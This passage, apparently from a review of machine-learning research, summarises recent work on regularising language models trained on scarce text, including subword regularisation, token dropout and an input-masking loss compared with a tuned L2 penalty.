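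Overfitting returns when text is scarce, and recent work mostly addresses it by adding noise to the text instead of to the network's units. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) splits words into pieces at random during training, and the gains were largest when the models trained on only 100 MB of text. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) argues that regularisation should depend on how predictable each token is, because repeated training does not harm all predictions equally. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) trains ordinary next-word models on many random variations of the same text.

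Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much such noise helps when the L2 penalty is already well tuned. They trained models with repeated passes over the same 100 million tokens and added a second loss, computed on the same text with random tokens blanked out. In a model with 1.4 billion weights, this lowered the loss on new text from 3.347 to 3.317, and it helped at every model size and with every random seed. They estimate that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, the gain matches that from training on about 1.3 times as much text. Input noise therefore has a benefit that an L2 penalty does not provide, but most of the improvement came from the L2 penalty. In a model with 257 million weights, a much stronger L2 penalty, tuned together with the learning rate and the number of passes, cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. Xue and colleagues could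 not make the same comparison for unit dropout, because training broke down when they combined it with weight decay.
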